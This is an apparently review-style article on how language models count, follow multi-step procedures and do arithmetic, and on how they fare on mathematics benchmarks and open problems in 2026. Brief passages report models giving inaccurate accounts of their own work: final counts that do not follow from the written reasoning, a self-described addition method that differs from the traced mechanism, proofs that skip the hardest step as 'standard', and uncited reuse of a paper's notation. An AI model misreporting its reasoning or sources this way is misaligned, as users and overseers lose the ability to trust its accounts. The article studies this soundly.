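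The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, reached by Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Later models are not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, but Opus 4.7 stayed below 160 and Opus 5 reached 179 or less, depending on the reasoning setting.

Median capacity rose from 35 for 2023 models to 56 for 2026 models, a factor of 1.6, while the amount of text a model can take in grew about 80-fold. The 2023 median is uncertain because the study includes only four models from that year. The median for 2024 models was 27, so capacity has roughly doubled since then.

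### An abrupt collapse

Dai and Fan retested ten models five times each around their counting limits. Claude Fable 5 still got at least 80% of answers right at about 313 items, but no more than 20% at about 345. Across the models, this drop in accuracy typically occurred over a range equal to a tenth of the model's counting capacity.

Claude Fable 5's accuracy falls much more sharply with length than random slips would cause. If a model had a small, constant chance e of losing its place at each item, its accuracy at length n would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Accuracy would then fall to 20% at about seven times the length at which it was 80%, because ln 0.2 is about seven times ln 0.8. For Claude Fable 5 the ratio is 1.1, so the decline is concentrated around a particular length.

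Many of the wrong answers are off by a few items, others are round numbers regardless of the true count, and some are off by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the boundary. To test whether writing the number out caused this, Dai and Fan also asked for the answer in words and as separate digits, but the same error remained common. When asked for only the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 tries at lengths up to 479. It had evidently dropped 100 from the count and kept the rest, though the error could still have occurred in its written reasoning.

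These patterns are stable enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that advertised a range of Claude models. All eight names they scanned had nearly the same limit and the same wrong answers, and the operator confirmed that they all used one model. Two scans of the same model can still differ by 20% to 30%, so the results can't rank models that are close together.

### When the symbol changes

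A general procedure for counting would work equally well with any symbol. The table shows how far some models counted with different items and separators. All except Gemini 3.7 Flash had reasoning switched off.

| Model | a, commas | α, commas | Chinese character 汉, commas | a, spaces | a, section signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
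| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 72 | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 84 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost 90% of its capacity when section signs replaced the commas, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost none. The number of tokens per item explains very little of this.

Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the way of writing accounted for 6%. The models' share was high partly because their capacities differed so much. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, differences between models accounted for 39% and the way of writing for 30%. A capacity of 50 therefore describes a model's counting with one particular symbol and separator, not its general counting limit.

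### Why more reasoning rarely helps

Dai and Fan compared the counting capacity of 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change was zero, even though reasoning lets a model count item by item before it answers. The typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

The limit on output length is an obvious possible explanation, since 16 of the 77 models ran out of tokens while reasoning. When Dai and Fan reran these 16 with four times the token limit, the median change over all pairs rose from zero to one item, though ten of the reruns still didn't reach a clear counting limit.

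Their explanation is that a written note is useful only if the model can connect it to a place in the text. A person can cross out each letter while counting, but a model can only add text after the prompt. It can write "50", but when the letters are identical, nothing shows which one was the fiftieth.

Tasks with landmarks support this. In one, the prompt contains a shuffled set of links between words, and the model has to follow the chain from word to word. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count only about 90 items, followed chains of up to 299 links. It also kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions, the most Dai and Fan tried, with no loss of accuracy. The length of the input or the calculation therefore can't explain why it fails at 90 letters.

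Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the answer didn't follow from the visible work. Many models copied out the sequence and counted their own copy, which no longer matched the original. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was the correct count.

The comparison is less clear for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because, even with reasoning off, it often ignored the instruction and counted in its visible reply. In a separate test that cut replies off after 128 tokens, its apparent limit fell to between 39 and 65 items, where it began to write out its count. When allowed longer replies, it counted correctly up to at least 320 items. Written counting therefore seems to help at least one model a great deal, and the "off" setting hides its use.

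A line of code would count the letters without error if it received the right ones. When the models had to copy the sequence into a tool themselves, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied accurately up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond those lengths, the tool would correctly count a faulty copy. Software that passes the original text directly to the tool avoids this problem.

Dai and Fan did not test people. A person counting 600 identical letters on a screen without pointing or marking would probably lose count too, so a capacity of several hundred is not obviously worse than human, though a limit of 12 is harder to defend on these grounds.

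### Counting and long tasks

Models that count further tend to have longer time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Better models may simply be better at both, so Dai and Fan controlled for an index of general capability from Epoch AI. Among 24 models, the remaining correlation was 0.74. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the uncertainty is greater still because models from the same company are not independent.

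This link came from a search through 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance finding more likely, but it remains significant after a standard correction for that search (p < 0.004). It is less certain that counting capacity helps predict a model's horizon. Adding it to the capability index improved the predictions by about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the plausible range for the improvement ran from −0.24 to 0.30.

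Other results are evidence against a close connection. Counting capacity fell from 622 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 133 in Opus 4.8 with reasoning off, while the score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the ARC-AGI puzzles, went up. Dai and Fan also gave two models a second task to do while counting, to look for a capacity shared between counting and other work. In single scans, applying a rule to a row of digits seemed to cut counting by 36% and 28%, but the effect disappeared when they repeated each scan five times. Two other effects, one in each model, held up better.

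Dai and Fan propose that counting measures "task modeling", the ability to keep a running summary of everything that has happened. They say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long-running work. Agents normally keep notes about files, messages and test results, which have names and can serve as landmarks, so it is unclear why a limit that appears only without landmarks would restrict them.

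### Following a procedure of up to 95 steps

Counting leaves the model to find its own method. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, spelled the method out. Their prompts define two starting numbers and then a list of simple operations on earlier results. With S₁ = 4 and S₂ = 3, a short procedure in this style would be:

> S₃ = S₁ + S₂
> S₄ = S₃ × S₂
> S₅ = S₄ − S₃

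The results are 7, 21 and 14, and the model must return 14. The team made 55,000 such problems with 5 to 95 steps. They tested 15 open-weight models, from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5 with 1.1 trillion, but no commercial frontier models.

Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95. Small errors add up, so a model can score 20% on long procedures even if it follows almost every step correctly. For example, a model that got each step right 98.3% of the time, independently, would solve 92% of the five-step problems and only 20% of the longest. The measured five-step average was below 92% partly because two of the 15 models solved almost nothing at any length.

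Repeated multiplication also produced results beyond 10¹⁹⁰, which no one would compute without a machine, and accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. When all the values in a procedure stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% as procedures got longer. This decline is much smaller than the headline one, but it shows that length matters even with easy numbers.

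Accuracy was also about 24 points lower when a step could use results from up to seven steps earlier than when it could use only the most recent one. A program checked each written step from the ten models that usually showed their work. In the longest procedures, these models completed an average of only 28% of the steps before their first mistake. Most first mistakes were arithmetic errors, but the share that came from losing track, such as using the wrong earlier result or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest.

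Some of these mistakes are minor. Magistral Small, a Mistral model, completed 52% of the steps when each value had to be accurate to 0.1%, and 85% when an error of 1% was allowed. Missing answers made up a large part of the failures, 28.8% at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95 steps. A missing answer fails the task, but it is poor evidence that the model can't do the arithmetic.

Seven of the ten models made a wrong step but still reached the right answer on 12% to 20% of the problems. A wrong step can be harmless if no later step uses the value it produced. Grading only the final answer misses these cases, as it does with olympiad solutions.

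The steep decline probably doesn't apply to stronger models. In Dai and Fan's running-total task, Claude Sonnet 5 solved essentially every problem with up to 320 updates, and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 95%. That task is easier because it involves a single value that only goes up or down, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Panda and colleagues. But Panda and colleagues don't show that a current frontier model would fall to 20%.

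### Knowing when a quick method applies

Working out 98 × 34 digit by digit is correct but tedious. It is easier to calculate 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34, which gives 3,332. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such methods, which it calls shortcuts, and can identify when they work. These shortcuts are legitimate mathematics, unlike the cues that let a model pass a test without the skill.

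SenseMath has 4,800 multiple-choice items with numbers of 2 to 16 digits. Each item has a version with a clear shortcut, one where the shortcut helps only a little, and a control where it supposedly doesn't help. SenseMath tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and the open-weight models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B. All are small or dated by the standards of late 2026.

The models used a quick method on only 20% to 39% of the four-digit items that allowed one when told to reason step by step, and on 68% to 86% when told to rely on number sense and easy calculations. The number-sense instruction raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 15 points on eight-digit numbers, but the two 8-billion-parameter models gained nothing or got worse. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some long calculations and made the quick methods look better than they are.

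The models did badly when they had to judge whether a problem had a quick solution. GPT-4o-mini always answered yes, so it scored 100% on the problems with a quick method, 0% on the controls, which had none, and 66% overall. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered no on 16% of the controls, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 21%. When GPT-4.1-mini was given a finished solution, it classified the method correctly 91% of the time.

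Some of the controls are questionable, however. One gives 33 × 87 with the options 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871. Elimination works here, although the paper says it is impossible. The answer must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, which rules out 2,973 and 3,187, and it must be divisible by 3, which rules out 3,031. Another control is 47 × 40, which most people would solve quickly as 47 × 4 with a zero added. It is reasonable for a model to answer yes to such items. Zhuang and colleagues filtered the items before the judgement task, which may have removed some of these. GPT-4o-mini failed to reject a single control, which would still suggest poor judgement unless nearly all the controls were faulty.

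The models also had to invent a pair of problems, one with a quick method and one without. Between 2% and 24% of the attempts passed all six automatic checks. The usual fault was a product like 4,800 × 2,100, which has round-looking numbers but still takes some work to calculate.

### A count that doesn't reach the answer

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model that gives the wrong count never had the right one, or had it and failed to use it. With open-weight models, researchers can look inside. Such a model passes each token through a stack of layers, and after every layer the token has an internal state, a list of thousands of numbers. A linear readout estimates the count as a weighted sum of these numbers:

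estimated count = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the numbers in the state. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit sequences whose length they know, then test the readout on other sequences.

Dai and Fan estimated sequence length from the internal layers of six models from five companies, with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters. At lengths the models could count, the early-layer readout, rounded to a whole number, was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time. The last-layer readout was much less accurate. Past the counting limit, the early readout still rose with the true length in all six models, though more slowly, while the last-layer readout fell. The early layers therefore carried information about length that didn't reach the output. But no readout gave the exact count past the limit, so the results don't show that the models had the right answer internally and failed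 to output it.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3.2, the correct count could be read from the same layer where the wrong answer formed. For some models, replacing the spaces between words with commas corrected the answer, which is hard to explain if the model never represented the count.

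A count that can be read from a model's internal states may still play no part in its answer. To test this, Dai and Fan changed those states and checked whether the output changed. Editing the count at the final token alone had almost no effect, but shifting it at every item in the middle layers moved the answer in three of the six models. They also replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a sequence of another length. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model, counting then continued exactly from the other sequence's total in 10 of 13 cases. The same edit worked in 9 of 20 cases in Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 in gpt-oss-120b. This is good evidence that these three models use the stored count, at least within their limits.

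### Numbers that models compare better than they can state

The same kind of gap appears when models compare numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, February 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models, with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters, could pick the larger of two numbers when only one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. A linear classifier applied to the models' internal states picked the larger number in the mixed-notation pairs with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy.

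The test is a little unfair to the model, which saw one solved example, while the classifier trained on many labelled comparisons. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always named the second number, whatever its size, so they may not have been doing the task at all. After ordinary training on such questions, the seven models averaged 91.6%, so much of the gap came from a lack of training on this kind of question.

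Yuchi and colleagues then tried to improve the internal comparison by adding a second training goal that rewarded states from which the classifier could read the right answer. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, with gains in six of the seven models. This suggests that a better internal comparison leads to better answers, though unlike Dai and Fan, they didn't edit the states directly. GPT-4.1, whose internal states they couldn't examine, answered 94.2% of the comparisons correctly, so the gap may be mostly a weakness of small models.

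### Arithmetic from many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how four open-weight models get from two numbers to an answer, which neither of the studies above explains. The models were two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, the model whose arithmetic varied with how common the numbers were. They answered without written steps, on problems such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to about 1,000.

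To find which components mattered, the researchers ran the model on one arithmetic problem, replaced a single component's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. Most of the computation took place in a small share of the model's neurons, about 200 in each of the middle and later layers. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. For example, one in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range.

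Suppose a second neuron boosts numbers that end in 8, because 16 − 8 = 8, and a third boosts results between 155 and 165. The first neuron leaves 31 candidates, the second cuts them to 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves 158, the right answer. Only the first neuron comes from the study, but the real mechanism works in this way, adding up the small effects of many more rules, none of which subtracts. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which differs from both a remembered table of answers and the column method taught at school. In Llama 3 8B, they could match 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

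In 2025, Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds two numbers. One path estimates the sum while a parallel path computes the last digit, and the two combine to give the exact answer. When the model is asked how it did the sum, its output describes the textbook method of carrying the one, so a model's own account of its method is poor evidence of what it did.

### Whether partial rules can count as competence

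Competence is a stable ability to solve a whole class of problems, so a model can have it without using a textbook method. If a model's partial rules together give the right answer to every sum below 1,000, the model is competent at those sums. The adding circuit in a pocket calculator is also built from simple parts that can't add individually. People mix methods too, such as remembering that 7 × 8 is 56, rounding 98 to 100 and checking the last digit.

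A calculator's designers arranged its parts so that every sum that fits on the display comes out right, and they can prove it. Nobody arranged the neurons in Llama 3 this way, so only testing can show where its rules leave gaps. Nikankin and colleagues traced the mechanism on sums that the models had got right, so their analysis can't show how common the gaps are. A rule for results between 150 and 180 also gives no reason to expect a right answer when the result is in the millions.

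*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of research on how models handle numbers, distinguishes understanding a number's value, however it is written, from carrying out a procedure correctly. The second includes a requirement to get the right result for numbers longer than any in the training data. A set of rules tied to particular ranges of numbers would not meet this requirement, however well it did on shorter numbers.

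The condition is fair for a model that can write out its work but too strict for one that has to answer at once. Most people can't multiply six-digit numbers in their heads, but that doesn't mean they don't understand multiplication. They can do it on paper because the written method breaks a long problem into small ones they can already do. Similarly, a model that adds column by column needs partial rules only for single digits and a carry, a class small enough to test completely. Its competence at long sums then depends on whether it keeps track of its place, and the running totals suggest that some commercial models can do so for hundreds of steps.

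## Harder benchmarks and how quickly they have been solved

When the best models reach the ceiling of a mathematical benchmark, researchers usually write a harder one. In *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, Skuse begins this sequence with the Mathematics Dataset, which Google DeepMind released in 2019. It contains well over 100 million computer-generated questions that a bright schoolchild could answer, such as finding the sum of −841880142.544 and 411127.

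| Benchmark | Start | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Dataset | 2019 | about 35% (2019) | over 90% (2023) |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 20.6% (a fairly small model, 2021) | 92% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| MATH | 2021 | 3.0% to 6.9% (2021) | 94.8% (o1, 2024) |
| AIME | a yearly student exam | 95.0% (GPT-5, 2025 exam) | 98.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | under 2% (2024) | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro, spring 2026) |
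| FrontierMath Tier 4 | mid-2025 | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro, spring 2026) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026) |

Models took about two years to master GSM8K, about three to master MATH, and a little over one to master Tier 4, so the time hasn't shrunk steadily. The difficulty of the tests has changed much more. A GSM8K question takes a schoolchild a few minutes, while a Tier 4 question can take a specialist several days.

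### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to stay hard for a long time. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which had to be new and unpublished so that no model could have read a solution. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a specified structure.

Every answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object that a program can check. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and clarity. They also tried to limit the chance of guessing the answer without doing the work to no more than 1%, but a model still doesn't have to prove its answer.

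The models can run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem, and they submit a short program that returns the answer.

OpenAI funded the benchmark. It commissioned and owns the first 300 questions, and it can see their solutions, apart from the held-out ones described earlier.

### From under 2% to 98%

At the launch in November 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the hardest and thought that, in the near term, solving them without an expert in the area would take something like a graduate student from a related field working with AI and algebra software. Less than a year later, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

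OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on a corrected version of Tier 4. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each scored 87.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI tests models on the 41 unpublished problems in this tier, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers.

OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain much of this. Anthropic had no access, and its Fable models still solved 36 problems. Epoch AI had withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI and removed only seven problems from the tier when it corrected the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have solved at least 12 of the withheld problems.

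The company describes Tier 4 as saturated. That was only partly true by the stricter definition, which also requires the leading models to be statistically indistinguishable. On 41 problems, the difference between 40 and 36 correct answers could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.20, Fisher's exact test), but the difference between 40 and 30 could not. Still, Tier 4 has almost no room left to show that a later model is better than GPT-6 Astra.

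### Errors in 42% of the problems

When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found that about 1 in 20 had an error that needed correcting. In May 2026, it used AI to help review the whole benchmark. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably right. A month later, after human review, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported the final figures.

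| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Of the 350 problems, 147 (42%) had errors. The error rate was similar in Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. Epoch AI could repair nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 but had to drop 7 of the 19 faulty ones in Tier 4.

The 5% and 42% estimates may count slightly different kinds of error, and the 5% estimate came from an early version of the benchmark without Tier 4. These differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap, since the rate of fatal errors flagged in May was already more than six times the early estimate.

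Errors are hard to find in problems that few people can solve. A teacher can check a GSM8K answer in a minute by solving the problem. A reviewer who would need days to solve a FrontierMath problem will probably read the author's solution instead, and may miss an error in it. The reviewer also can't tell by intuition whether a 30-digit answer is right.

Once models can solve most of a benchmark, the answers that differ from the key help identify likely errors in it, as in the cleaning of GSM8K. In 2024, models failed on nearly every problem, so their failures didn't help distinguish a wrong key from a hard problem. A very hard benchmark may therefore have the most undetected errors while people are citing it as proof of what models can't do.

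Correcting the benchmark raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's summary. We would expect this if wrong answer keys had lowered every model's score by about the same amount. People who used FrontierMath to compare models were therefore not badly misled.

People who had used FrontierMath to judge how far models were from mastering such mathematics were misled more. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models then available could solve less than 70% of the benchmark. If a third of the answer keys were wrong, even a perfect solver would have scored only about 67%, so part of the models' apparent limit came from errors in the keys. Some of the rise from 38% to 97.6% on Tier 4 also came from correcting the test.

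### First Proof: research questions graded by mathematicians

First Proof is a project by mathematicians who collect questions from their colleagues' research. Each contributor has already solved their question but hasn't published the solution, so the problem is solvable and no model has seen the answer. Models have to write a full proof, and experts grade it.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to solve them. Together, models solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but it was hard to tell how much people had helped them. For some problems, OpenAI submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

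For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which got one prompt per problem, and three "harnesses" built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls one or more models many times and has them check and improve their work.

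Thirty referees graded the 39 solutions, with at least two referees per solution, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning repairs so routine that the referee wouldn't need to see them.

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness built by a team mostly from ETH Zürich. Castelvecchi (2026) reports its score as six in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Howlett (2026) reports it as six or seven in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, because some solutions were close to the line between minor and major revisions.

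Research is harder to grade than an exam, as one borderline case shows. The third problem was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who set it had connected it to a known conjecture and could prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality for a family of values that included new cases. The referees passed its answer, although neither solution settles the question for every p.

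The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. The second problem is a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently proved. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof would solve the variant fairly quickly, but that one who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it by adapting his argument, and two of them reused his notation without citing his paper. No system made real progress on the fourth problem, which is in geometry. But one solution to the fifth problem, about equations with random noise, impressed the referees with an approach different from the human one.

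Referees often complained that a solution explained the routine parts in great detail but skipped the hardest step, sometimes by calling it standard. A program that only compares final answers would not detect this.

Before the test, the organisers tried the ten problems on strong models, including the ordinary GPT-5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of them. The set is therefore harder than a random selection of similar questions, which lowers the scores a little.

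In October 2026, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round with ten new problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. By the organisers' count, each system or its predecessor had solved two fewer in June. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Costs also fell, from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for the OpenAI model.

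With ten problems per round, a rise from seven to nine could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.58), and the two rounds used different problems. The difference between systems is much clearer. A harness built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none of the ten, although it cost about $2,000 to run. First Proof notes that open-weight models had seemed only about four months behind on general benchmarks. Harder tests can therefore reveal gaps that easier ones miss.

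The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. The best system scored nine out of ten, so the next round, due in January 2027, may already need harder problems.

### Problems that nobody has solved

First Proof uses problems that people have already solved, which limits how hard the problems can be. FrontierMath Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched as a pilot in January 2026, removes this limit by using questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Since nobody knows the solutions, Epoch AI chose problems for which a program can check a proposed solution.

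A Hadamard matrix is a square grid filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had long looked for one with 668 rows. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill such a grid, far too many to try, but checking a candidate takes only 222,778 comparisons between rows, which a computer can do almost instantly. In August 2026 a team of three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of this size.

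Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four levels of importance for the problems, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". It estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems probably can't be solved in the required form, because the object to be found may not exist or may be too large to check. Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, so it doesn't give models a percentage score.

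The benchmark had grown to 50 problems by the end of July, but Epoch AI's log also lists several removals. It removed two problems because the checking programs might not have recognised a correct solution, and another because a counterexample might be too large to check. Epoch AI also dropped the first problem that AI had solved, a question about hypergraphs, after deciding that it wasn't important enough.

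Assigning credit has been just as hard. A team that used AI solved a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a famous object in algebra, and Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human. One team member had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI didn't solve alone.

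### FrontierMath Erdős

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, rather than an object that a program can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore requires proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied all 68 of its conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

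Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none.

Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10%, and by the rule of three, a score of zero is compatible with a rate of up to 4%. The benchmark run alone therefore can't show that GPT-6 Astra is better than the others. Repeated attempts, some with larger budgets, are better evidence of what it can do.

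| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | not settled | 0 of 172 |

The first two successes were clearly not luck. For the 56 others, failure is weaker evidence of inability, because most had only a few attempts. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem still fails three times in a row about 30% of the time. More attempts would probably have settled a few more cases, but the extra attempts already made had brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

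Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Take a set of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. How small can the largest number be? Doubling each time gives 2ⁿ⁻¹, but one can do better: 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have 16 different sums, and the largest is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number, N, can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction ε, however small, there are such sets with

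N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ

The best earlier construction had reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ.

Requiring proofs in Lean makes the score underestimate mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

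By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. This count isn't comparable with the original 3% score, because it includes everyone's attempts at any cost, but it shows how quickly even a list of unsolved problems can shrink. As solutions appear online, later models may train on them, and testers will have to leave those problems out.

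### What is missing from announced solutions

In his International Congress of Mathematicians lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao set out the weaknesses of such results as evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom list four weaknesses: companies announce successes but not failures, companies often don't disclose the cost, it is unclear how much people helped, and parts of a solution may already have been in the literature. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

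OpenAI's October 2026 release is more informative than earlier announcements because it lets readers estimate a rough success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 372 results, or about 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions, which would be about 6% of the problems posed. Most of the other results are special cases.

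A smaller experiment had similar rates. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports Lean proofs for 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. Lean can check the proofs, but someone still has to decide what counts as a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine Erdős results were statements from seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously settled four.

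Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's 372 results used $100 to $1,000 of computing, not counting failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the cost per result would be about 11 times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. This would still be cheap for a solution to an important open problem.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all the results. But the company published the prompts for only ten of them. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

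Choosing open problems doesn't by itself remove the fourth weakness. An open problem has no published solution to copy, but the main idea may be in a paper on something else, as with the Möbius band. Much human research also combines known ideas in new ways, so such a solution is still an achievement, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would do on a problem that needs a new idea. In July 2026, before the largest results of the year, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

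### The proofs of autumn 2026

In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed, they posted a Lean proof, which took less than 48 hours to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided who should get the money, because its rules predate AI.

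When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced a smaller advance on gaps between primes. For more than a decade, the best result had been that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the bound to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186.

These results are strong evidence that AI systems can construct long, correct and new arguments. The systems can't have memorised proofs that didn't exist yet, and a lucky final answer isn't enough to pass a proof checker. GPT-6 Astra also wasn't repeating what Erdős had conjectured when it disproved conjecture 1. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised in 2024 that language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". This is very hard to defend for the systems of late 2026, unless "genuine" means something that a correct proof of a famous conjecture doesn't demonstrate.

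The weaknesses Tao identifies matter less for this claim than for others. Unreported failures don't invalidate a proof, so one success is enough to show that a system can do something. But they matter a great deal for estimating how often it succeeds. Human help matters for both questions, and it is still unclear how much of the Riemann hypothesis proof to credit to Alpöge and how much to Claude.

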